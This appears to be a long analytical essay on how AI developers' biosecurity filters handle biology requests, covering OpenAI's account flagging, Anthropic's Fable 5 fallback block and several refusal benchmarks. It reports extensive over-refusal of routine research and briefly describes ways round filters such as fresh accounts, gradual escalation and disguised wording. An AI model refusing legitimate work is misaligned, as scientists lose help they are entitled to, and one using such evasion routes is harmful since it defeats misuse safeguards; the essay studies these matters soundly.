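Most of these safeguards treat a question the same way whoever asks it. However, OpenAI could already move a suspicious account to stricter filters with GPT-5.6, and it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to adjust its own refusals as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model refuses more readily, and across a wider range of dual-use risks, when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk.

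This is a sensible use of information that a single question lacks. In the cost rule for classifiers, an account's history changes the probability that a question is dangerous. A question about growing a virus might have a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous when it comes from an ordinary account, and a one-in-a-thousand chance when the user has repeatedly asked for help with weapons. A developer can refuse that user without making the product worse for ordinary users.

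The benefit depends on flagging the right people. A virologist whose normal work resembles misuse could lose access to a whole field instead of one answer. An attacker can also open a new account, which has no history to flag. OpenAI says it combines various signals and keeps changing its thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge how often it flags the wrong person. OpenAI has also been more specific about hacking than about biology. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stricter boundary only for cybersecurity, where the company was most worried about the new model.

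OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refuses fewer harmless ones. It calls this a "Pareto improvement", a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. The comparison covers sensitive topics in general, and the biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) complicate the claim. OpenAI scored four tests of laboratory knowledge twice, first as usual and then counting every refusal or safe completion as a correct answer. The difference between the two scores shows how often Astra withheld an answer.

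| Test | OpenAI's threshold for concern | Astra's score | Score if withheld answers count as correct | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 4.0 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 7.3 |
| Scientists' own unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 15.0 |
| Practical knowledge related to threats | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 26.7 |

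Astra withheld answers most often on the test closest to weapons, as the policy intends, but it also withheld about 15% of the answers about protocols that working scientists had used in their own laboratories. OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes this mostly to safety training. Some of those protocols may be sensitive, so the refusals weren't necessarily mistakes. But the results suggest that the people who notice fewer needless refusals may not be laboratory scientists.

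OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but not as Critical, the next level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four current tests for Critical.

### How general is general enough?

A rule that withholds detail works best against novices. In Active Site's trial, many participants who tried to assemble DNA used the wrong starting materials, and a general account of the method would not have corrected that mistake. Without specifics from the chatbot, a beginner has to find them elsewhere and recognise which ones are right.

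The same general answer is more useful to an expert, who can supply the missing details. A trained virologist might learn from a single sentence which of several approaches is most promising. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at identifying which routes to harm would be most effective for the least effort, and that advice is useful even without a protocol. OpenAI's definition of meaningful facilitation includes ideas as well as procedures, so the policy can forbid such an answer. The model then has to recognise danger in a short, general reply, which has fewer obvious warning signs than a list of quantities and temperatures.

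The opposing argument is that general answers add little for experts, who can already read review articles and ask colleagues. This is probably true of textbook material, but it is less convincing for an agent that can search obscure publications and combine them in minutes. OpenAI's outside experts thought trained users would gain from that ability.

A user might also build up detail by asking a series of questions, each slightly more specific than the last, or by spreading them over several sessions. OpenAI considers the risk low and cites the novice quizzes as evidence, but those lasted an hour, while the threat it describes involves weeks or months of persistent use. Account monitoring is a more relevant protection because it can examine a pattern of requests.

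There is also no agreed point at which an explanation becomes an instruction. OpenAI concedes that its boundaries sometimes conflict with the views of experts, who disagree among themselves, and says its policy errs on the side of caution. The second monitor's modest precision partly reflects this difficulty, since its test included borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand. The refusals a model learns in training can also weaken between versions, as SecureBio found with the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which seldom refused requests for help evading DNA screening. GPT-5.6 Sol still answered about a third of the high-risk questions on BioTIER, which counts a general reply to a restricted question as a refusal. So either OpenAI accepts more detail than SecureBio would, or the model often gives more than OpenAI intends.

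Among legitimate users, these limits mainly hinder people who do laboratory work. A school pupil or a patient rarely needs more than an explanation, and ChatGPT can usually give one. A doctoral student with a failed virology experiment needs troubleshooting, which OpenAI withholds from the general public. The company offers vetted organisations more detailed dual-use answers through a trusted access programme, while still blocking help with weapons. A student or independent researcher outside those organisations gets only the general answer.

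## Claude Fable 5: almost all biology blocked, then reopened in steps

A year after OpenAI published its limits on laboratory detail, Anthropic introduced a block that affected almost anyone with a question about biology. When it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026, it had a weaker model answer most biology questions instead. Anthropic has since narrowed the block several times, but as of December 2026 it still advises professional biologists against relying on Fable for research.

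### Why a narrow block no longer seemed enough

Anthropic released the model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved organisations that defend important software. Fable 5, with all its safeguards on, went to the public. Both have the same weights, so only the safeguards keep Fable 5 users from using the abilities available in Mythos 5.

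With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic mainly worried about a novice making a known weapon, and it blocked a narrow range of weapons questions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives two reasons for no longer trusting that approach. Well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and models had become better at scientific work. A novice has to ask about the weapon eventually, but a trained team could ask about a series of research problems that look like any other laboratory's, and a filter built to recognise weapons questions could miss many of them.

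Anthropic has a separate threshold for this danger. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thinks that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

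The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to defend crops against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three teams without one beat them all. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a small sample, and no team worked without the model for comparison. Still, the result is what one would expect if the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge.

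In another test, models had to predict whether modified versions of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy would still form their outer shell. Mythos 5 outperformed an AI tool built specifically for proteins, even when using only its own reasoning. Companies that develop gene therapies need this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Other results were more reassuring. Five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model produced few original ideas and over-optimistic plans, and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. It scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, only slightly above the 52% scored by GPT-5.5, a rival model with much lighter restrictions. The case for a wide block therefore depends more on the research exercises than on written tests.

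### What happens to a flagged question

Anthropic uses fallback, so a user whose question is flagged usually still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, describes the process in its apps:

1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, uploaded files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.
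2. If a classifier flags the request, the system runs it again on one of Anthropic's Opus models, in the same conversation. At launch this was Opus 4.8, and for biology it is now Opus 5.
3. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the block again, because the flagged message is still in the conversation.

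Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation so they can decide what to do next. Companies that use the model through the API get a refusal by default and have to set up fallback themselves. Since the autumn, they have also been charged for biology requests that the classifiers block before an answer begins. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but it also applies to scientists' harmless questions that get blocked.

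The Opus models have their own, narrower filters, so a request for help with a weapon should fail there too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 doesn't need the wide block because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Fallback works only if the developer has a second model that is useful but weak enough to be safe behind a narrow filter.

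### Releasing early with a crude filter

Anthropic knew the filter was too strict. It later estimated that developing a more precise one before launching Fable 5 would have taken weeks or months. According to the system card, the company prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards.

A wide block is quicker to build because the classifier only has to recognise that a request is about biology, whereas a narrow classifier has to separate dangerous biology from harmless biology, even when someone disguises the request. ChatGPT agent has a second monitor that checks what the first one flags, but with Fable 5 a single flag was enough to send the request to the weaker model.

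Fallback also made the wide block easier to defend, because wrongly blocking a request does much less harm when the user still gets a good answer from Opus 4.8.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and every kind of block, including those for computer security, so it mostly reflects people who never mentioned biology. Biologists could expect to be blocked nearly every time they asked about biology.

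### Proteins, cancer and "hello"

Complaints began almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting an answer from the weaker model. By the time the article came out that week, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained that the word "cancer" set off the filter, as Claburn reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026). Mike Famulare, who models disease spread at a research institute within the Gates Foundation, found that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 at the start of almost every session. In one session he had typed only "hello!", and he said no files or code had been loaded. The classifiers also check stored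 memory, so notes from his earlier work might have caused the block, but that is a guess.

The filter also flagged programming work on biology software. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. He had already converted several of his laboratory's programs, mostly with the help of Opus models. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes spending some time writing detailed instructions for Fable 5, which immediately flagged them and offered to pass them to Opus 4.8. Translating code between programming languages requires no new biology, but his instructions presumably contained many biological terms.

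Anthropic told Claburn on 10 June that its safeguards were too strict and that it was working on the false positives in biological research. Two days later, the company withdrew both models because the US government had placed export controls on them. It restored access after a couple of weeks of negotiations, according to Patro, but most of biology stayed blocked until August.

Some of the anger in those first days was about a different safeguard. Anthropic had planned to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers to some questions about building advanced AI. It dropped the secrecy within about a day and apologised, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained in a much-quoted post that he had been refused help with "AI for cancer". His complaint was about the limits on AI research, not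 the biology block.

The biology fallback was supposed to be visible from the start, but Famulare called it a "silent switch". He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded the change of model in a separate log instead of in the answer.

### Which model were the evaluators testing?

That log also caused trouble for organisations that test AI models independently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says several of them struggled to tell which model had produced an answer. The article reports that one of them, Artificial Analysis, saw Fable 5 fall back to a second model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and published a blended score for the two models.

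Vals AI, another testing organisation, published two sets of scores. One included the answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

| Test | Flagged questions answered by Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a range of professional tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The block made almost no difference on the general index, but on the science questions it dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th when refusals counted as failures. The gap of nearly 38 points means that Fable 5 must have declined at least that share of the science questions and that Opus 4.8 then answered them correctly. So on exam questions, the wide block was a serious problem only for people without fallback.

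Fallback works less well on longer tasks, where Fable 5 has its biggest advantage. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators found that Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks, sometimes partway through. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

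Some evaluators also objected to a rule, introduced with the model, that Anthropic keeps all requests and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, would not expose its private questions under that rule.

The block also made it hard for outsiders to check whether it was justified. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and computer security questions, and Mythos 5 was not public. Evaluators without special access therefore could not measure how good the model was at biology.

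### What changed in August

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and restricted content, this time describing harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would let them through. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised list and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

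Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram that orders requests from harmless to harmful and marks where the classifier begins to block. The table below uses the diagram's four zones. The table's examples come from Anthropic's description of the update, and the diagram does not assign them to zones.

| Zone | Examples | At launch | After the August update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Explaining symptoms or a blood test, learning biology | Many requests blocked in practice | Mostly answered |
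| Safety margin | Very probably harmless requests close to dual-use work | Blocked | Fewer blocked |
| Dual-use | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Blocked | Blocked |
| Clearly harmful | Help with a biological weapon | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic stopped blocking requests in the safety margin but continued to block dual-use and harmful ones. Students and patients gained the most, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Researchers in virology or drug development gained little, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional work in those fields.

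The diagram shows dual-use and harmful requests on the same side of the line, but users would see them handled differently. Fable 5, the best model, answers everyday questions, and Opus 5, the second best, answers most of the dual-use research questions that Fable 5 passes to it. Neither model should help with weapons, and Opus 5 has its own filter to stop such requests.

The filter still wrongly blocked some questions. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, it had become a running joke by then, with one user saying that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

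### What the 85% leaves out

Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to work out how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, and the fall in fallbacks alone does not show this. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests and the new one flags 150 of them, including every request that really was dual-use or harmful. If there were 100 such requests, 50 of the remaining flags are wrong, but if there were only 10, 140 are wrong.

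Anthropic also gave no miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier lets through. It said only that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the new classifier being better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could reduce wrong blocks without letting more dangerous requests through. This is plausible, because the launch classifier was crude and the new one had much more detailed rules to learn from. But without a miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

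There is reason to keep some of these details private, because they could show an attacker where a filter is weak. But a single overall miss rate would reveal much less, and OpenAI publishes comparable figures for its monitors.

### A different line for computer security

Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that people may use the model to find flaws in software but not to develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. Partly because of this change, the filters wrongly blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Anthropic divides computer security by stage of work, whereas its biology filter still mostly goes by subject, such as virology or toxicology. Programmers have to find a flaw before fixing it and can often fix it without writing a working attack, so the permitted stage covers much of what defenders need. The division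 is imperfect because attackers also have to find the flaw first. It would be harder to apply in biology, where researchers often have to do the hazardous step themselves, as the makers of live vaccines do.

### The wide block spreads to Opus 5.5

That autumn, Anthropic extended the wide biology block to Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that it recommends for most everyday work. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, as they do with Fable. As ordinary models improve, more users will probably encounter safeguards that Anthropic first designed for its most powerful model.

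The autumn runs of BioTIER provide the outside measurements that were missing in August, but for Opus 5.5, not Fable 5. Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November. SecureBio found that it refused about 99% of the restricted questions both times.

Opus 5.5 answered about 54 of the 144 harmless questions before the change and about 82 after it. Only 60 of the 144 are close to the boundary, so at least 30 of the roughly 90 questions it refused before the change must have been on ordinary subjects such as immunology or biochemistry. The roughly 62 it still refused afterward could nearly all be boundary questions.

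The stable refusal rate suggests that Anthropic removed many mistaken blocks without letting through more of the dangerous questions. This holds only for BioTIER's single, direct questions. In the apps, many people who asked such questions would have received an answer from Opus 5 instead of a refusal.

Opus 5.5 remained much stricter than Anthropic's models from the spring. In November it refused about 16 more restricted questions and at least 42 more harmless ones than Opus 4.8, which has the narrower filters, had refused in SecureBio's first tests. The gap in harmless answers is large, and the improvement within a single week suggests that at least part of it was avoidable. Anthropic can argue that refusing more harmless questions is justified because a dangerous answer from a more capable model does more harm.

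Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. SecureBio quotes its system card as reporting that Anthropic had continued to reduce false positives since Fable 5.1, but SecureBio's published comparison does not include a score for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged biology questions still go to Opus 5, while flagged computer security questions go to the older Opus 4.8. The help page still lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects likely to trigger a fallback, and says that "a large fraction" of dual-use questions may trigger one, which implies that some now get through.

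### Was the wide block justified?

Anthropic's best argument is that the launch left almost nobody worse off. Opus 4.8 had been its best public model until Fable 5 came out, and biologists could keep using it. Everyone else got a better model sooner than if the company had waited for the revised classifier. That classifier arrived about eight weeks after the launch, which fits the company's estimate that waiting would have taken weeks or months. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", but expected the company to adjust them over time.

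Critics can reply that biologists lost a much better tool, even if they kept the old one. Anthropic's own claims suggest that this loss was large. At the launch, the company said Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster and had produced strong candidates for nine of 14 drug targets. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported these results alongside the news that Fable 5 would send questions about biological and chemical research to an older model. If the results hold up in other laboratories, each month of blocked research could delay useful medicines. Wrong blocks and missed dangers therefore both do more harm when a model is more capable, and a developer has to weigh both.

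The founder of Abliteration.ai, which helps customers remove safeguards from models, raised another objection, telling Claburn that people will not accept a few companies controlling what information they can have. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern doesn't depend on his motives. Anthropic decided what counted as dual-use, and scientists who disagreed could send feedback or apply for special access.

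It is also uncertain how much the block protects against the attackers Anthropic worries about most. In the system card, the company acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Classifiers on the public product would not prevent that, though Anthropic did not think such states were making it a priority. The classifiers are more useful against groups that have money and trained staff but lack the means to break into a leading AI company.

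The block would also achieve less if those groups could get similar help from a competitor. Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those on any other leading model. Anthropic maintains that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities unavailable elsewhere. If so, strict filters on this one model do prevent harm, but Anthropic's claim depends on tests it ran or commissioned.

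On balance, the wide block was a reasonable way to launch. Anthropic had some evidence of a serious danger, it told users when another model was answering, and that model was good. The crude classifier also blocked harmless requests, such as one for an explanation of protein, but Anthropic has since corrected many of these mistakes. The continuing block on dual-use research is harder to assess. It affects the people who could do the most good with the model, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of small exercises. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified organisations more permissive access, but everyone else who works in virology or drug design has to use Opus 5 instead.

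## BioSecBench-Refusal and RefusalBench: what filters do to ordinary research

The complaints about Fable 5 came from individual scientists, so they could not show how often safeguards stop legitimate research or whether those safeguards also stop dangerous work. Two experiments published in 2026 measured both. Neither included Fable 5, but in each, several leading models refused to help with a large share of ordinary research.

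### Routine work and hidden hazards

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 107 research tasks written by 14 specialists. The specialists adapted 61 routine tasks from published research. In one, the agent has to come up with small proteins that would bind to a toxin in cobra venom, a task that resembles work on antivenom. The specialists invented the other 46 tasks, each of which looks like normal research but conceals a biological hazard that an agent can notice only by working through the biology.

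An agent here is a model combined with software that lets it open files and run programs. Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They ran each Anthropic and OpenAI model in two software packages, which made 16 combinations in all. They gave each combination every task three times.

The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most in both groups. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work, which is the reverse of what a safeguard should do. The gap grew with the task's biosafety level, from level 1 (harmless microbes) to level 3 (microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled).

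Wintermute and colleagues treat the refusal rate on routine tasks as a measure of strictness, and accept that developers may choose different levels. They point out that a model that refuses these tasks is stricter than the scientific journals that published the methods. But a developer could reasonably be stricter than a journal, because an agent does the analysis for whoever asks, while a journal only describes the method.

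The authors work at two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio. LatchBio sells AI tools to biologists, so refusals affect its own customers. It also offers AI developers safety tests, audits and checks on users, according to its page *Latch Biosecurity*. Co-author Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. These interests could influence which tasks the authors consider routine, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, because only two of the 107 tasks are public.

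### Filter blocks and the model's own refusals

In most combinations, the majority of refusals were API-level blocks by the provider's filters. OpenAI's filters blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

This comparison probably understates how often GPT-5.5 would refuse without the filter, because the model can't decline a task that the filter has already blocked. The filter left 60% of the tasks unblocked, and GPT-5.5 declined about one in 15 of those. The blocked tasks may well have been the ones it was most likely to decline, so its own refusal rate could have been much higher than 4%.

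Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge each task instead of doing it. The filters again blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, but the model itself now refused 20%, about five times as many as before. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught slightly more of the hidden hazards, between 14.5% and 19.6%, up from 13%. That is between seven and nine of the 46 hazardous tasks, up from about six.

The paper treats this as an early sign that a model's reasoning can find hazards that filters miss. The figures also fit a simpler explanation: asking a model to look for danger makes it more likely to refuse tasks of every kind. The gain on hazardous tasks is a little more impressive than it looks, because a refusal counted as correct only if the agent also named a relevant type of risk.

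Grok 4.6 provides better evidence that a model's own judgement can help, because its refusals came almost entirely from the model itself. When LatchBio later gave it the same tasks, Grok 4.6 refused more than half of the hazardous ones and answered more than half of the routine ones, whichever software it ran in. No other model LatchBio had tested did both. A model can do both and still make many mistakes, but the result shows that a developer can catch more hidden hazards without blocking most routine research.

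### Do the filters react to words or to biology?

Across the 16 combinations, refusals of routine and hazardous tasks rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that safeguards react to the wording of a request more than to the underlying biology. The routine tasks contained many terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The hazardous tasks lacked obvious warning signs but still contained technical terms that might trigger a filter.

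The correlation by itself is weak evidence for this, because stricter safeguards block more routine tasks and more hazardous ones. Suppose four developers used the same classifier with different thresholds. They might block 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of routine tasks, and 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of hazardous ones. The correlation would be about 0.98, even though the classifier was good at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones.

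The sample is also smaller than it seems. The 16 combinations come from four companies, and eight use Claude models. If Anthropic protects those models with similar filters, the correlation may largely reflect a difference between Anthropic and the other three companies.

The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is more informative, because a difference in strictness alone would not produce it. But the specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to get past a superficial check, so it is unsurprising that filters flagged them less often. For the same reason, the low catch rates are weak evidence of how well safeguards stop people who disguise their requests less carefully.

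Developers may also have intended some of the routine refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. A filter that blocks published work on a dangerous virus may therefore be applying the policy correctly. OpenAI tells users that rewording a request does not change whether its policy allows it, but a filter that applies the policy can still respond differently to different wordings.

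Other tests suggest that safeguards respond to both wording and content. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on biosecurity tasks, two Claude models and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at a task whose wording disguised its purpose. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and found that most blocks on biosecurity tasks came almost immediately, probably in response to the request itself. On its other biology tasks, most blocks came once the model had begun the analysis, typically after four commands. Something in the data or the model's own work had apparently set off the filter.

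However, Fable 5.1's refusal rate also depended heavily on the software around it. On one set of biology tasks, the model refused 49.3% of the time in one package and 16.8% in the other. The biological questions were the same, so the filter must have been reacting to something else, perhaps the instructions each package adds or the way it has the model work. This is better evidence of sensitivity to surface features than the correlation is.

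### The same request about a different protein

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, controlled the wording more closely. They work at a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had noticed that one provider would answer a routine request while another refused it. To measure this, they wrote 141 requests about designing or analysing proteins on a computer. The requests form 47 bundles of three, and those in a bundle set essentially the same task for different proteins:

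- The *benign* version concerns a human protein with no known security risk.
- The *borderline* version uses a protein from an organism that needs a level 3 laboratory or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority.
- The *dual-use* version uses a toxin, or a protein from an organism that is on the US government's control list or needs the highest level of laboratory protection.

One bundle contains three versions of a request for a new protein that binds tightly to a target. The targets are, in order, EGFR (a common target of cancer drugs), a tuberculosis protein, and a bacterial toxin. If a model helps with the first version and refuses the third, the target is most likely the reason, because the task is the same.

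Weidener and colleagues sent each request five times to each of 19 models, and a panel of other language models classified the answers. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A low refusal rate can mean that a model recognises legitimate research or that it refuses almost nothing. To tell these apart, Weidener and colleagues added 15 control questions that openly ask for help with something harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of the attempts. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one attempt in 75, so their willingness to help scientists is not evidence of good judgement.

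Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of the benign requests, 93.1% of the borderline ones and all of the dual-use ones. After adjusting for the type of task and the target, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for these models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval is wide (5.7 to 77.6) because the comparison includes few models. Safety policy was the stated reason for 2,218 of the Anthropic models' 2,223 refusals. Weidener and colleagues think this uniformity points to a fixed filter, although their test could not fully separate the filter's effects from the model's.

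In RefusalBench, even when the target was an ordinary human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. These requests name no dangerous organism, so alarming names cannot fully explain the refusals. The refusals may depend on how directly someone could use the result, but Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that particular terms in the task may also trigger them.

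### Why a refusal rate ranks models wrongly

A model can achieve a high refusal rate by refusing everything. *Youden's J*, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, takes account of this:

$$J = \text{share of dangerous requests refused} - \text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

A model that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. The table gives two versions of the score. One counts the dual-use requests as dangerous, and the other uses the control questions instead.

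| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Control refused | J (dual-use) | J (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
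| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but barely distinguishes a human protein from a toxin. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate yet has the best score on both versions of J.

The refusal rate can also make a worse filter look like an improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75.0% of all requests, and Opus 4.7 refused 90.9%. Both refused every dual-use request, so the increase came entirely from other requests. Of the 23 requests that Opus 4.7 newly refused in most of its runs, 21 were about ordinary human proteins.

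J depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores poorly if a model should refuse dual-use requests, but very well if it only has to refuse openly harmful ones. The paper mainly uses the first definition, while Applied Scientific Intelligence's public table, *RefusalBench*, ranks models by the second. Both definitions are defensible, because a dual-use request can have a protective purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for instance, might become the basis of an antidote.

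J also weights both kinds of error equally. A developer who worries more about missed dangers could reasonably prefer Sonnet 4.6, which refused every dual-use request, to Grok 4.20, which answered about 18% of them at least in part.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64% of the dual-use requests, adding caveats or leaving out some of the substance. These could include both good safe completions and usable methods with a warning attached. Weidener and colleagues plan to examine the content in a later study.

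### Why BioTIER found so few wrong refusals

These results seem to conflict with *BioTIER*, in which most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. SecureBio called the refusal of legitimate science a minority problem. In one respect RefusalBench agrees, since 13 of its 19 models refused no more than 6% of the benign requests. The two tests differ mainly on how severe the problem is in the few models that have it. The table compares six models that took both:

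| Model | Harmless questions refused, BioTIER | Benign requests refused, RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11–14% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0–2% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0–2% | 4% |

Differences between the questions are a better explanation for gaps this large than the choice of models or the passage of time, which are unlikely causes because both sets of results date from the spring of 2026. BioTIER's harmless questions range from stem cells to the history of weapons treaties, and only six of the 144 are about protein engineering. Every request in RefusalBench is about proteins, and many ask for a method that a specialist could use. GPT-5.5 can therefore answer nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions and still refuse most of the requests in RefusalBench.

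RefusalBench also uses single requests without tools, so length is not the main difference between these two tests. Short questions can cause many refusals if they are specialised enough. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two sets for experts, on human pathology and molecular biology.

The tests also differ on which refusals count as mistakes. BioTIER puts research methods with clear potential for misuse in its restricted set, so a model is credited for withholding them from the public. BioSecBench-Refusal includes published dual-use research among its routine tasks. Refusing to help with the same virology experiment could therefore count as a success in BioTIER and as an obstacle to legitimate work in BioSecBench-Refusal.

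Filters are also more likely to disrupt the long tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, because a block at any step can end the whole task. Suppose a filter had a 2% chance of blocking each step, independently of the others. It would rarely block a single question, but it would stop a 30-step analysis about 45% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a filter that allows the first few will often allow the rest, but a longer task still has more chances of being blocked.

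Filters also change so quickly that these figures will soon be out of date, though researchers may notice little improvement. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 in September, a month after Anthropic had narrowed Fable 5's biology block, and the model still refused all of the longest tasks and answered only seven of 100 in one set on drug development. LatchBio advises scientists to set up a fallback model so that they don't lose completed work if a block interrupts an analysis.

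## Five misuse cases reported by Anthropic in September 2026

In both refusal tests, specialists had decided beforehand which tasks were dangerous, but a company has no such list for what its real users ask. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It admitted that it could not tell what the scientists intended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, most of it unrelated to biology. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

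### The five cases

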